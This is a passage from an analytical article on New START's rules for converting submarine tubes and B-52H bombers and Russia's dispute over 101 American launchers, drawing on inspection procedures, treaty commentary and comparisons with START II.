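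Article IV of the treaty generally barred a country from basing nuclear and non-nuclear heavy bombers together, presumably because two aircraft of the same type are easy to confuse. The Third Agreed Statement allowed the United States to keep both nuclear and converted B-52Hs at one air base, as it had told Russia during the negotiations that it planned to do. In exchange, the converted aircraft became open to inspection. During a Type One inspection of such a base, the hosts gave the number and type of converted bombers present and marked them on the site diagram. The inspectors could then choose up to two and check that they were still incapable of employing nuclear weapons, without using up an additional inspection. The arrangement lasted until the owner had converted its last nuclear bomber of that type.

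The Ninth Agreed Statement did the same for submarine tubes. It let an owner convert some tubes on a submarine while others still held ballistic missiles, so one boat could have loaded, empty and converted tubes at once. Converted tubes did not count against the treaty's limits. In each Type One inspection of a submarine base, inspectors could choose one converted tube and confirm that it still could not launch a missile. They kept this right for the life of the treaty, which the two governments extended for five years in February 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service.

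For these inspections, the visiting country had to give at least 32 hours' notice before its team landed, but it could wait up to four hours after arrival to name the base. A country that had secretly restored some bombers would therefore have had only about a day and a half to hide this at every base where it had done so.

Even when inspectors examine only two aircraft at a time, their chance of catching a violation grows with its size. Suppose a base has 20 converted bombers, and the inspectors pick two at random and can always recognize a restored one. If the owner has restored one bomber, the inspectors have a 10 percent chance of finding it. With five restored, the chance of finding at least one is about 45 percent, and with ten it is about 76 percent. Three separate inspections would raise the chance for five restored bombers to about 83 percent. A state that restored a single bomber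 would probably avoid detection but would gain very little.

The same reasoning is weaker for submarines. If a boat has four converted tubes and its owner has restored one, inspectors who choose one of the four at random have a one in four chance of finding it. They can only examine submarines that are in port, and the ten Type One inspections a year also had to cover missile and bomber bases.

Three other groups of converted weapons had their own arrangements, mostly with fewer checks.

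| Converted weapons | First showing | Later checks |
|---|---|---|
| B-1B bombers, once the United States had converted all of them | One exhibition within a year of entry into force | One Type Two inspection a year, at either of two bases, of up to three aircraft |
| Four Trident submarines refitted for cruise missiles | One exhibition of each within three years | Six inspections in total, no more than two of any one submarine |
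| Five interceptor silos at Vandenberg | One exhibition of all five within three years | One further exhibition if Russia asked for it |

The B-1B was the simplest case. The United States had already given up the bomber's nuclear mission, and with no nuclear B-1Bs left, none could be hidden among the disarmed ones. Under the treaty, aircraft converted before the exhibition counted as non-nuclear as long as they had the distinguishing features that inspectors recorded there.

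For the cruise missile submarines, Russian inspectors could choose two tubes instead of one, but only if the submarine was at a base during a Type One inspection there. With six inspections over the rest of the treaty for four large submarines, Russia could check them only occasionally.

New START also provided an easier way to recheck stored aircraft. Bombers awaiting conversion or elimination at Davis-Monthan Air Force Base still counted as deployed. The Air Force had sealed many of them against dust and sunlight, so opening each one for every inspection would have been inconvenient. At an initial exhibition, Russian inspectors could look inside the weapons bays of one sealed bomber of each type and then put tamper-proof seals on the bays. On later visits they checked only that the seals were intact. This confirmed that nobody had loaded a nuclear weapon, which is easier than determining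 whether an aircraft could carry one.

According to the commentary, either side could also temporarily exempt a base from inspection in exceptional circumstances, which could have delayed these checks. One example it gives is an air base supporting military operations. Countries convert bombers so that they can keep flying conventional missions, which makes bases with converted bombers likely candidates for exemption. The two governments agreed that exemptions should be infrequent and that neither would use them for purposes inconsistent with the treaty.

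### Why the United States preferred this approach

American officials had a practical reason to want conversion, because New START's lower limits left less room for disused weapons that still counted toward them. *Deployed and Non-Deployed Launchers*, a State Department fact sheet, says that each side would have to decide whether to "eliminate, convert, or retain older systems" within the limit of 800, and that the limits gave the United States "considerable flexibility" in configuring its forces.

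Submarines show why this flexibility was useful. The United States planned to cut the number of missile tubes on each Trident submarine from 24 to 20, beginning in 2015. Converting four tubes on each of six submarines removes 24 tubes from the count, as many as scrapping one submarine, and all six can still go to sea. A navy that wants to spread its missiles among many boats, so that an enemy cannot destroy them together, would much rather convert tubes than scrap a submarine. START I did not allow this because its rule for a submarine's tubes was all-or-nothing.

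The same argument applied to bombers, because an air force can use a converted B-52H in a conventional war. Cutting off its wing would also have ended its nuclear role, but it would have prevented conventional use, which the treaty was never meant to limit.

The savings were smaller for weapons that nobody wanted to keep, but the commentary mentions some. A state could convert or eliminate a weapon at any declared facility or where the weapon stood, which saved the time and money needed to move it to a special site. The Congressional Research Service notes that filling a silo with gravel could be far cheaper than blowing it up.

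Russia also gained from looser rules. It had pressed for easier treatment of mobile missiles, arguing that START I's restrictions on them affected only Russian forces. New START dropped the separate limits on stored mobile missiles and launchers, along with the requirement to shorten the trucks. The United States accepted this partly because it agreed that missiles able to survive an attack made the balance more stable. Each country therefore got looser rules where the old ones had affected its forces most, and the United States could present flexibility as a principle that served both.

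Defenders of New START's procedures argued that the other side could return to check that a conversion had not been undone. They did not claim that restoration was impossible. A country could openly return a tube or bomber to service by notifying the other side and counting it toward the treaty limits again. The rules therefore had to prevent only secret restoration, and a reasonable chance of detection might be enough to do that, because a rival that discovered the violation could respond in kind.

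The Congressional Research Service also points to changed circumstances. The two countries had negotiated START I as adversaries, but by 2010 they were "far less concerned with choking off avenues for potential evasion schemes" than with keeping up cooperation and openness. Its most concrete example is mobile missiles. The Soviet Union had built dozens of new missiles a year in the 1980s, but Russia was adding fewer than ten a year, and some estimates suggested it would struggle to keep even the 700 deployed missiles and bombers the treaty allowed. After 15 years of START I data, the United States also had a good idea of what Russia had.

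Russia's shortage of missiles made cheating on its part look unlikely, whatever the removal procedures were. The United States had no such shortage, so this was less relevant to the American conversions that Russia would have to trust. An American submarine would sail with converted tubes beside working ones, and Russia's assurance depended heavily on its inspectors being able to board that submarine again.

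## The 56 submarine tubes and 41 bombers, and Russia's objection

Between 2015 and 2017 the United States converted 56 submarine tubes and 41 B-52H bombers and removed them from the New START count. All the submarines stayed in the fleet, and most of the bombers kept flying. On February 5, 2018, the deadline for the reductions, Russia's Foreign Ministry said it could not verify that the conversions had disabled the tubes and bombers for nuclear use. The two governments never fully settled the dispute.

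### The submarine tubes

The tubes are on the Navy's 14 Ohio-class submarines, which carry the Trident II missile. The Navy deactivated four of the 24 tubes on each boat as planned, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Navy Columbia (SSBN-826) Class Ballistic Missile Submarine Program*.

Crews reportedly removed the gas generators, which eject the missiles, and bolted the tube covers shut. The War Zone's *Russia Says Its Own New Weapons Are Exempt* (2019) also mentions a steel plate that seals each tube. The Protocol's list of conversion methods included removing gas generators. It also included narrowing or shortening the tubes, but the reported work did not go that far.

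The Navy did the work late and quickly. It first reduced the number of tubes some time after September 2016, more than five years into the treaty, according to the nuclear analyst Hans Kristensen (2018) in *New Data Shows Detail About Final Phase of US New START Treaty*. Kristensen (2017), in *New START Data Shows US Implementation, Questions About Bomber Force*, reports that nine of the 14 submarines appeared to be down to 20 tubes by March 2017. The Navy finished the other five, two of them in dry dock for refueling, by September 1, 2017.

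*New START 2017* (Kristensen, 2017) put the American total of launchers and bombers at 820 in March 2017. Deactivating the last 20 tubes reduced it to 800, the most the treaty allowed.

### The B-52Hs

The Air Force converted the first of the 41 bombers, aircraft 61-1021 of the Air Force Reserve's 307th Bomb Wing, at Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana in the summer of 2015, according to Air Force Global Strike Command's *AFGSC completes first New START bomber conversion*. It converted the last in early 2017.

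The most detailed public description of the work is in a letter that Russian officials sent to American lawmakers in December 2018, which The War Zone quotes. According to the letter, technicians removed the "nuclear code enabling switch" and an interconnection box, and mounted an inhibitor plate for the switch. They also removed cable connectors and capped the loose bundles of wire. The names suggest this equipment let the crew unlock a nuclear weapon by sending it a code.

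The list includes no change to the weapons bays or underwing pylons. New START named both as places to modify, so the United States seems to have used the treaty's other option, a procedure that the owner devises itself. The Air Force had a good reason to leave the bays and pylons alone, since a bomber that could no longer hold a nuclear cruise missile might have had trouble holding a conventional one. Global Strike Command said that the conversion preserved the B-52's full conventional capabilities, and Kristensen notes that the converted aircraft can carry the JASSM-ER, a long-range conventional cruise missile.

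Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in 2015 that converted B-52Hs were also supposed to look different from the outside, to make Russia's monitoring easier. An inspector can tell from an outward mark which aircraft the Air Force has declared converted, but still has to look inside to find out whether the switch and wiring are gone.

Counts of the fleet in service in 2026 give 30 conventional-only B-52Hs. The other 11 of the 41 that the United States declared were presumably in storage. Global Strike Command had planned to convert 30 operational aircraft and 12 stored at Davis-Monthan Air Force Base, one more in total than the United States later declared. This is consistent with the size of the operational fleet, which is 76, because the Air Force had 46 nuclear B-52Hs in 2017.

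The Air Force converted the stored aircraft to avoid having to destroy them under the treaty, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The usual argument for conversion was weaker for these bombers because nobody was flying them. The United States kept the disabled bombers in reserve, which would naturally worry a rival.

### The training silos

Russia added four silos to its complaint. The Air Force uses them to train the people who work on Minuteman III missiles. Two are at F.E. Warren Air Force Base, and the other two American ICBM bases have one each. The United States reported them as "silo training launchers" under START I, but under New START it called them "training silos" and left them out of its data.

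New START counts a silo training launcher if it is a "full-scale" silo launcher set aside for training. The United States says its training silos are replicas that could never launch a missile, so they are not launchers. Russia replies that the treaty has no category called "training silos" and that a government cannot take a launcher off the count by renaming it.

The War Zone saw no evidence that the silos were fully functional or even connected to a launch complex. But "full-scale" could refer to size alone, in which case an exact replica would count. Russia could also fairly ask why the United States had stopped reporting silos it had reported for years. A visit would probably have answered most of this, since an inspector could see whether a silo had the equipment to fire a missile. F.E. Warren has reportedly offered the public a tour of one.

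### A total of 800 or 901

The U.S. Department of State published a full breakdown of the American total for March 1, 2019. The table compares that total with the total when everything Russia disputed is added back.

| Launchers and bombers | Declared by the United States | With the disputed items added |
|---|---|---|
| ICBM silos | 454 | 458 (4 training silos) |
| Submarine tubes | 280 | 336 (56 converted tubes) |
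| Heavy bombers | 66 | 107 (41 converted B-52Hs) |
| Total | 800 | 901 |

The limit was 800. The United States declared exactly that number, but by Russia's count it was 101 over. Even if Russia had been right only about the four training silos, the United States would have been in breach, at 804.

Russia alleged a breach only of the limit of 800. The dispute had less bearing on the other two limits, 700 deployed missiles and bombers and 1,550 warheads. The 56 tubes would have added nothing to either total, because an empty tube does not count as deployed, but the bombers might have. In February 2018, according to the Arms Control Association, the United States declared 652 deployed missiles and bombers and 1,350 warheads. If all 41 converted B-52Hs had counted as deployed, the totals would have been 693 and 1,391, still under both limits. By September 2021 the United States was declaring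 665 deployed missiles and bombers, and 41 more would have brought the total to 706, above the limit of 700.

The United States had other ways to get down to 800. It kept 50 empty Minuteman III silos "warm", or ready to take a missile, and all 50 counted toward the total. Kristensen saw no strategic need for this. Filling the silos with gravel would have lowered the total by almost as much as converting the 56 tubes, and Russia could have watched by satellite. The conversions let the United States meet the cap while keeping the silos and all 14 submarines.

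The 56 tubes are nearly three submarines' worth, at 20 tubes each. In March 2019 the United States had 239 Trident II missiles that were not in tubes, more than enough to fill them. But it also had 71 empty tubes that already counted under the treaty, and a government planning a sudden expansion would presumably have loaded those first.

### How the complaint grew

Russia raised the matter privately before it did so publicly. In their December 2018 letter, Russian officials said they had been unable to corroborate the conversion of the submarine tubes since 2015, according to Pawlyk's *Russia Claims US Violating Treaty Over 'Unverified' B-52 Bombers, Missiles* (2019). In 2017 the two governments reportedly considered a joint statement setting out their differences, but they did not issue one.

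Seven weeks before the deadline, Mikhail Ulyanov, head of the Russian Foreign Ministry's arms control department, was still speaking mildly about the rules. In Interfax's *Moscow reaffirms intention to meet scheduled obligations under New START* (2017), he noted that the treaty lets a country remodel nuclear bombers into non-nuclear ones, "after which they are no longer counted", and that it does not deny either side the ability to redeploy weapons. His examples were empty launchers, which count toward the 800, and stored warheads, which no limit covers. He was describing what New START permits and did not say that the United States had converted its bombers properly, so his remarks did not concede the American case.

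On February 5, 2018, the ministry announced that Russia had met all three limits, with 779 launchers and bombers against the 800 allowed. It noted the American claim to have done the same. *Russia confirms commitment to New START treaty* (TASS, 2018) reports that the ministry then objected that the United States had met the limits partly by converting launchers and B-52Hs in a way that Russia could not verify. The ministry also objected to the training silos. Its statement was restrained and called for mutually acceptable solutions.

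The ministry gave the numbers on February 27, five days after the State Department announced the American total of 800. TASS's *Russia urges US to ensure that contested points on New START Treaty* (2018) reports that the ministry listed 56 Trident II launchers, 41 B-52Hs and four silos, and cited the Protocol's requirement that a converted weapon be incapable of its former function. It called the issue one "of principal importance".

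Russia's position hardened over the rest of 2018. In the spring Vladimir Ermakov, by then head of the same department, said that Russia would discuss extending New START only once the United States had returned to full compliance. On October 8 the ministry claimed that the American total still exceeded the limit by 101 and called this "unacceptable", according to TASS (2018). The Jersey Evening Post reported that Russia was raising the issue for the first time, although the ministry had published the figures that make up the 101 (56, 41 and four) in February.

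Russian officials took the unusual step of sending the December letter to members of Congress rather than to the administration. It was unsigned, and the Wall Street Journal obtained a copy in January 2019. Besides complaining about the conversions, the officials defended some Russian activities that worried Washington and argued that New START did not cover several new Russian weapons, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-powered underwater drone. The War Zone concluded that Moscow was using the conversion dispute to make its own possible violations seem less serious. That may well be true, but Moscow's motive doesn't affect whether a B-52 with capped wires can still carry a nuclear weapon.

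In February 2019, Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov accused Washington of stonewalling Russia's repeated requests for a verifiable solution (MPR News, 2019). Two years later, the two countries extended the treaty without resolving the dispute, despite the condition Ermakov had set. Russia evidently thought the treaty was worth keeping even with the extra 101 launchers and bombers it believed the United States had.

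Russia continued to object after the extension. On May 24, 2021, the ministry published both countries' data and repeated that the United States was 101 over the limit, according to TASS's *Russia publishes data on number of strategic offensive arms* (2021). Euronews (2021) noted that Russia said the same day it was drawing up proposals for the agenda of a possible summit between Vladimir Putin and Joe Biden. The ministry raised the conversions again with that September's data.

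After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the dispute became part of a larger quarrel between Moscow and Washington. Early in 2023 the State Department found that Russia was violating New START by refusing inspections, and the Russian Foreign Ministry replied on February 8 that any concession would be "unjustified" until Washington gave up its hostile policy, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Suspends New START*. Putin suspended Russia's participation later that month. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia Concerning the Expiration* (2026), issued the day New START expired, February 5, 2026, said one reason for the suspension was the "unsatisfactory state of affairs" in carrying out certain aspects of the treaty.

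### Three different claims

Over these years Russian officials made three claims, which are easy to run together because the ministry usually added them up to get 101.

One objection is that the United States could undo the work. In the letter to Congress, as The War Zone summarizes it, Russian officials raised the concern that technicians could rapidly reinstall the missing equipment and make the bombers nuclear again. They seem to have been right about the physical facts. Removing a switch and capping wires doesn't change an aircraft's structure, and a crew that bolts a cover shut can unbolt it. American officials did not publicly deny this, but argued that the treaty did not require anything more.

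Russia separately claimed that it could not confirm the result. The ministry's formal statements of February 2018, October 2018 and May 2021 made this complaint and did not use the word "irreversible". This was a sensible choice, because the Protocol expressly requires results that the other side can confirm. Russia could therefore accuse the United States of a breach without first proving that conversions must be permanent.

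Russian officials doubted both that the changes they had seen were enough to disable a weapon and that the United States had made the same changes to the weapons they had not seen. They had examined one converted B-52H by the end of 2015 and the converted tubes on one submarine, the USS West Virginia. They said it was hard, if not impossible, to verify the other 40 bombers.

The inspection quotas partly support the second doubt. With eight Type Two inspections a year, Russia could make about 16 during the two years in which the United States did most of this work. Those had to cover 14 submarines and 41 bombers, plus every other site and elimination that Russia wanted to check. Even if Russia had used all ten of its annual Type One inspections to recheck tubes at submarine bases, at one converted tube per visit with no repeats, it would have needed almost six years to see all 56.

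The inspections still gave Russia some assurance, since even a small sample can deter cheating. Russia did not publicly claim to have found a converted weapon that the United States had secretly restored. It objected that inspectors could find a sealed tube or a capped wire exactly as described and still not know whether the weapon was out of use permanently or only until the United States decided to restore it. Inspections could not answer that question because it was about what the United States could do later.

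The third claim differs from the first two because it concerns whether the four training silos had ever been launchers under New START's definition. The United States did not say that it had converted them, and Russia did not need to show that anyone could restore them. Without the silos, the alleged excess would have been 97 instead of 101.

American senators had also worried about ambiguous conversions. When the Senate consented to New START on December 22, 2010, it required an annual report on whether conversion and elimination procedures had created ambiguities that could defeat the treaty's purpose, according to the U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025). If the administration could not certify that there were none, it had to list every procedure that Russia had demonstrated in the BCC and that remained ambiguous, and explain what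 the United States had done about it. The Senate thus did not consider a Russian demonstration sufficient if it failed to convince American experts. Russia was asking for much the same treatment of the American tubes and bombers.

### What Russia asked for

Russia's public demands were vaguer than its complaints. The ministry asked for "mutually acceptable solutions" in February 2018 and a "constructive approach" in October. The War Zone interpreted the letter to mean that Russia wanted the United States to put the tubes, bombers and silos back into its declared totals. The United States would then have had to remove 101 other launchers or bombers to get back under the limit.

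The letter also describes a possible compromise. The United States had offered a written, cabinet-level declaration that it did not intend to return the converted B-52Hs to their nuclear configuration, and had offered to let Russian officials look more closely at the steel plates sealing the submarine tubes. The Russians called these offers "a step in the right direction" but not enough by themselves. They asked for options for "additional measures" and said they were open to additional inspections.

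The declaration understandably did not satisfy Russia, because a promise about intentions does not make a bomber any harder to convert back, and a later administration could change its mind. The offer on the tubes was more useful because it gave inspectors something to examine. But the plate was the part of the work that a shipyard could most easily remove, and a closer look would mainly have confirmed that it was still in place.

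None of the Russian statements named a physical alteration that would have settled the matter. The treaty's list included one. Making a tube too narrow or too short for a Trident would have been much harder to reverse than sealing it. Russia may have preferred to leave the engineering to the Americans, or it may have found it useful to keep the complaint open, and the evidence is consistent with both.

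### The American answers

The United States maintained throughout that it had done what the treaty required. It reported that it had been within the limits since August 2017, according to Voice of America, and did not change its figures when Russia objected.

By January 2019, The War Zone reports, American officials were arguing that New START does not specifically require a conversion to be irreversible, and that regular inspections gave Russia ample opportunity to check that the modifications were still in place. The Federation of American Scientists' *Despite Obfuscations, New START Data Shows Continued Value Of Treaty* (2019) adds that the United States insisted it had followed rules Russia had agreed to. It also reported that the two sides were still discussing the matter in the BCC, and argued that they could and should resolve it there. When Russia repeated the claim of 101 in May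 2021, the United States still maintained that it was in full compliance, The New Daily (2021) reported.

The U.S. State Department gave the fullest official reply in March 2023, after Russia had suspended the treaty, in *Russian Noncompliance with and Invalid Suspension of the New START Treaty*. It called the Russian claims "false" and said that the conversions made the tubes and bombers incapable of employing nuclear weapons. It also said that the United States had declared and demonstrated the procedures and exhibited the converted items to Russia. Russia had a right to inspect these items and confirm the results, and the department said it was "up to Russia to do so".

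By then Russia was refusing to host American inspectors, and the State Department said that nothing prevented Russian teams from coming to the United States. That is a good answer to the claim that Russia lacked access, and it weakens Russia's complaint that it could not confirm the conversions. But Russia had made that complaint for years while inspections were still running, and the State Department did not explain how an inspection could show that a converted weapon was more than temporarily disabled.

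The State Department also disclosed that, after "careful and constructive work", the two governments had reached an understanding on voluntary measures, beyond what the treaty required, to address Russia's concerns about the submarine tubes. It said that Russia had publicly acknowledged this, and it invited Russian inspectors to come and use the measures. The department did not describe the measures.

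The State Department did not mention any such understanding on the B-52Hs, and its reply did not discuss the training silos. The apparent progress therefore concerned 56 of the 101 disputed items. Tubes may have been the easier case, because a tube has a cover that inspectors can examine and a gas generator that is either present or absent. On a bomber, the evidence is a few components missing from an aircraft that the Air Force wants to keep fully capable of carrying conventional cruise missiles.

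## Whether New START required irreversible conversion, and who decided

The United States apparently never disputed that its crews could reverse the conversion of the submarine tubes. The two governments disagreed about whether New START allowed reversible conversions, and about whether Russia had to be satisfied with the conversion before the tubes stopped counting under the treaty. The Protocol is fairly clear on the first question and much less clear on the second.

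### The wording of the conversion rules

The Protocol let a state convert a submarine tube by narrowing or shortening it, by removing critical components such as gas generators, or by another method it devised. The Navy's reported work fits the second option.

New START's conversion rules do not contain the word "irreversible", and they include no test based on the time or cost of restoring a converted weapon. These omissions are informative because the negotiators had precedents for both tests. According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, START I defined "rapid reload" as the ability to reload a silo in less than 12 hours or a mobile launcher in less than four. New START's negotiators could have set a minimum time for restoring a converted tube in the same way. They could also have copied the cost test from the elimination rules, which cover weapons too expensive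 to repair.

The American commentary also says that inspectors could return to converted B-52Hs, cruise missile submarines and interceptor silos to confirm that the owner had not "reconverted" them. That check would be unnecessary if every conversion had to be permanent. Russia could accept that some conversions were allowed to be reversible and still complain that these were too easy to reverse, because the check would make sense whether restoration took a week or two years.

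The commentary is only the American account of a text that both countries signed. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Treaty text* (2010) dates the commentary to May 5, 2010, less than four weeks after the signing and about five years before the Air Force converted its first B-52H, so American officials did not invent this reading to defend the conversions.

The word "incapable" gives Russia's reading more support. An ordinary empty tube cannot launch a missile either, yet New START counts it toward the limit of 800, so a converted tube has to be incapable in some stronger sense. The United States would answer that an empty tube works once a crew loads a missile, while a tube without a gas generator could not eject one. The Navy had done more than empty the tubes, but the difference is how much work it would take to use them again, and the Protocol does not specify how much is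 enough.

Russia could also have argued that using a listed method was not enough for a conversion to count. For eliminated submarine tubes, the commentary describes the listed steps and a notification as "sufficient" to remove the tubes from the treaty. The passage on converted tubes has no such sentence. It lists the methods and adds that the procedures must make the tubes incapable of launching an SLBM, which suggests that this was a separate requirement.

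The United States could reply that the negotiators had already applied that test to gas generators when they named them as an example of a critical component. This seems the better argument for the Trident tubes. It does not help with the B-52Hs, which the United States apparently converted by its own procedure. No agreed list covered that work, so the case for it depends entirely on whether the aircraft could no longer deliver nuclear weapons and whether Russia could confirm this.

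### How Podvig changed his assessment

Pavel Podvig, an independent analyst of Russia's nuclear forces, looked into the dispute in February 2018 and then asked around for more information. He examined it again in April on his website, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces.

Podvig first concluded that "Russia probably has a point". The Protocol requires a conversion whose results the other side can confirm, and he thought the idea behind this was that Russia had to agree that the procedure worked. Refitting a gas generator and unbolting a cover might not be trivial, he wrote, but the tube could still hold a missile, so he thought it should count as a non-deployed launcher. If the United States wanted the tubes excluded from the count, he wrote, it should "pour concrete in them or do something similar".

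On April 18 Podvig added an update, after someone drew his attention to the list of methods in the Protocol. The owner could use "any of the procedures", including shortening a tube by filling part of it with concrete or removing the gas generator. Podvig conceded that Russia's point might not be as strong as he had thought, though he still saw some merit in it.

The correction matters because Podvig's first argument had treated Russia's agreement as the only available standard. The list shows that Russia had already agreed in 2010 to the removal of gas generators, but it does not settle what Russia had to be able to confirm afterwards. Podvig told one of his readers that New START's only standard was that the other side must confirm the conversion.

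Another reader asked what "critical components" meant for the tubes of Russia's RSM-54 missile, which have no gas generators. Podvig answered that Russia would have to remove something else, and pointed to the option of devising a method. If Russia had converted some of those tubes, American inspectors would have had to judge the removal of a part the Protocol does not name. The rule Russia complained about was clearer for American submarines than for some Russian ones.

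Russia may also have helped make the rule loose. Podvig understood that the negotiators wanted conversion to be simple and inexpensive, partly because Russia had complained about the cost of the START I procedures. This makes it harder to argue that the Americans exploited a gap Russia had no part in creating, though it does not make Russia's later objection wrong.

He was less troubled by the bombers. He guessed that the Air Force had converted the B-52Hs reversibly too, but he thought that no bomber conversion is irreversible. As he understood it, inspectors mainly look for a socket that connects a nuclear weapon's arming mechanism to equipment inside the aircraft. It is harder to verify that the equipment itself is absent. He said there were arguably other ways to tell whether a bomber still had a nuclear mission, but did not name them.

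### What Russia was entitled to confirm

Podvig's first reading of "confirm" gives the other side something close to a right of approval. The narrower reading is that the owner must do the work in a way the other side can check, and then allow the check.

The inspection rules fit the narrower reading better. After a conversion, the other side had 30 days to inspect but did not have to. If confirmation meant consent, a government could keep a rival's converted weapons on the count indefinitely by never sending inspectors. The commentary also describes weapons as leaving the treaty through conversion and notification, which are both steps the owner takes.

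The commentary's reference to "confirmation of the completion of conversion" suggests, by contrast, that confirmation was required. Even on that reading, it would confirm only that the owner had finished the work. An inspector could agree that the Navy had removed every gas generator and still believe that this was not enough.

After each visit, the inspection team leader wrote a factual report, with photographs, and could record such a doubt there as an ambiguity or comment. The host could add clarifications, and the two sides were to resolve factual ambiguities when possible. The report had no section for a verdict on compliance, so a disagreement about whether the work was sufficient would have gone to the governments.

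### A demonstration that did not have to convince

When a conversion method is in doubt, the Protocol requires the owner to conduct a demonstration. As Podvig quotes it, this applies if the procedures "are ambiguous or do not achieve the goals" of conversion. He points out that the treaty never requires the demonstration to be convincing.

The commentary widens the gap, because under it the owner "would not be obligated to delay" using a new procedure while the BCC discussed it. Suppose an air force plans to convert 40 bombers by a new method and its rival objects after the first one. The air force can convert the other 39 while the BCC discusses the objection. Even if the rival remains unconvinced, the owner has met its obligations and none of the 40 bombers counts toward the limit.

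The American commentary describes this duty in connection with procedures that the owner devises itself. For a listed method, such as removing gas generators, the owner had to hold a one-time exhibition of the first converted item. The duty to demonstrate therefore probably mattered more for the B-52Hs than for the submarine tubes. The United States said it had met both requirements. Russia remained unconvinced, and the Protocol provided no next step.

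START I had dealt with missing procedures in the opposite way. According to its *Article-by-Article Analysis*, a state could not eliminate tailless bombers until the joint commission had agreed on a method, and the same rule covered mobile missiles with a liquid-fueled stage. Without an agreement the weapon stayed on the count, so delay put its owner at a disadvantage. Under New START a converted weapon came off the count even if the other side objected, which left the risk with the side that doubted the conversion.

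A rival with a veto can refuse every method the owner proposes, so that obsolete weapons keep counting toward the owner's limit, while an owner that needs no approval can choose the smallest alteration it can defend. The 2010 negotiators accepted the second risk, which made sense while relations were fairly good and both governments wanted to cut costs.

Article VIII of New START required a state to take steps to protect the treaty's effectiveness and to increase confidence and openness, but only if the state itself determined that its actions could lead to ambiguous situations. The article might have helped Russia, but the United States thought its conversions complied with the treaty, so it could deny that there was any ambiguity to resolve.

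### The concrete and steel rings of START II

The two countries had once agreed on a stricter conversion procedure that left much less to argue about. It was part of START II, which never took effect, and it covered the reuse of silos that held Russia's heavy SS-18 missiles.

Russia would have had to take the missile and its canister out of the silo and pour five meters of concrete into the bottom. It would then have fitted a ring, no more than 2.9 meters across, into the upper part of the shaft, installed so that it could not be removed without destroying the ring and its attachment to the silo. Russia also agreed not to put a missile canister wider than 2.5 meters into a converted silo.

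To check the concrete in each silo, American inspectors could either watch the entire pour and measure the result, or only measure the silo's depth before and after. Depth was the distance from the lower edge of the closed door to the base of the silo before the pour, and to the top of the hardened concrete afterward. The inspectors could also measure the ring. None of these visits would have counted against START I inspection quotas. Russia could not do further conversion work on the silo until the inspectors had finished or, if none came, until 30 days after it reported completing the work.

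In later years the United States could have made four extra inspections a year of missiles in the converted silos, and inspectors could have checked each time that the ring was still there. So START II also relied on continued monitoring of converted silos. Its conversion procedure did not use the word "irreversible" either, and a determined crew could presumably have broken out the ring and the concrete, though this would have meant destroying something that inspectors had measured.

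| | START II: silo for a heavy missile | New START: Trident tube, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Physical change | Five meters of concrete and a ring no more than 2.9 meters across | Gas generators removed and covers bolted shut |
| First check | Inspectors measure the depth and the ring, or also watch the pour | Inspectors may examine the tube within 30 days |
| Later checks | Up to four extra inspections a year | One converted tube at each Type One inspection of a submarine base |
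| The missile | Owner destroys it or uses it for a space or upper-atmosphere launch | Owner may keep it |
| Effect on the count | Silo still counts as one deployed missile with one warhead | Tube no longer counts |

START II required far more work than New START for a smaller reduction, and the last two rows add to the contrast. Under START II, Russia would have had to eliminate every heavy missile it owned, including those in storage, so it would have had no heavy missile to put in a restored silo. Under New START, the United States could keep its spare Tridents. A converted SS-18 silo would still have counted, with a smaller missile in it, while a converted Trident tube no longer counted.

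START II, by contrast, let each country "reorient" up to 100 heavy bombers to a conventional role without making them incapable of carrying nuclear weapons. A bomber was eligible only if it had never counted under START I as a carrier of long-range nuclear cruise missiles. The country could return a reoriented bomber to its nuclear role on 90 days' notice, but could not then reorient it again.

Because reoriented bombers could still fly nuclear missions, the owner had to base them apart from nuclear bombers and keep its stores of nuclear bomber weapons at least 100 kilometers from their bases. Their crews could not train for nuclear missions, and the aircraft had to look different from nuclear bombers of the same type in a way that satellites could see. Podvig may have had these kinds of evidence in mind when he mentioned other ways of telling what a bomber was for.

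New START did not require converted B-52Hs to be kept at separate bases or to look different in satellite images, so Russia's confidence in the conversions depended more on the changes to the aircraft's electrical equipment.

START II supports both sides' arguments. Its negotiators had required five meters of concrete in Russian silos, so the absence of a similarly demanding rule from New START was probably deliberate, which favors the American reading. But Russia had been prepared to meet that requirement, and could fairly regard bolts and missing parts as a poor substitute.

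### Conversions Russia had already accepted

Russia's total of 101 disputed items left out other American weapons that the United States could in principle have restored. New START covered those weapons in separate agreed statements. One of Podvig's readers listed several of them and asked why inspections had been good enough for them but not for the Trident tubes and B-52Hs.

The largest group was the 96 tubes on the four Trident submarines that the Navy had refitted for cruise missiles. The Second Agreed Statement took them off the count in return for exhibitions and a few repeat inspections. The same rules would have applied to any ballistic missile submarine refitted for cruise missiles later, and the BCC would have set the number of inspections.

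The Seventh Agreed Statement contains a similar bargain for the five interceptor silos at Vandenberg. The United States gave up little by accepting the ban on further conversions of this kind, because it had never intended to make any, according to the Congressional Research Service.

Together the 96 tubes and five silos come to 101 launchers, by coincidence the same number as the items Russia later disputed.

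The First Agreed Statement let Russia keep its yearly inspection of the B-1B bombers after they were no longer counted. Once the Air Force had converted its last nuclear B-1B, the United States would declare the two B-1B bases, Ellsworth and Dyess, eliminated as treaty facilities. The aircraft would drop out of the shared database and, in the words of the commentary, would have "ceased to be subject to the Treaty". The same procedure would have applied if either country had converted every nuclear bomber of another type.

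These cases support the American position in one respect, because Russia had accepted that weapons could leave the count even if they could be rebuilt, as long as inspectors could return. It had accepted much the same for individual submarine tubes in the Ninth Agreed Statement and for B-52Hs in the Third.

The cases differ in what Russia knew when it agreed. The United States had converted the submarines and the Vandenberg silos before the signing, so Russia was accepting finished work and could bargain over how often to see it. But in 2010 the United States had not yet converted any Trident tubes for New START or any of the 41 B-52Hs, so Russia accepted a right to inspect those weapons without knowing how they would be altered.

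Converting a whole group, such as every B-1B or every tube on a cruise missile submarine, was also easier to accept than converting a few tubes on a Trident submarine. Each converted Trident tube was a few meters from 20 tubes that could still launch missiles, and the crew already knew how to fire them.

### What the two governments tried in private

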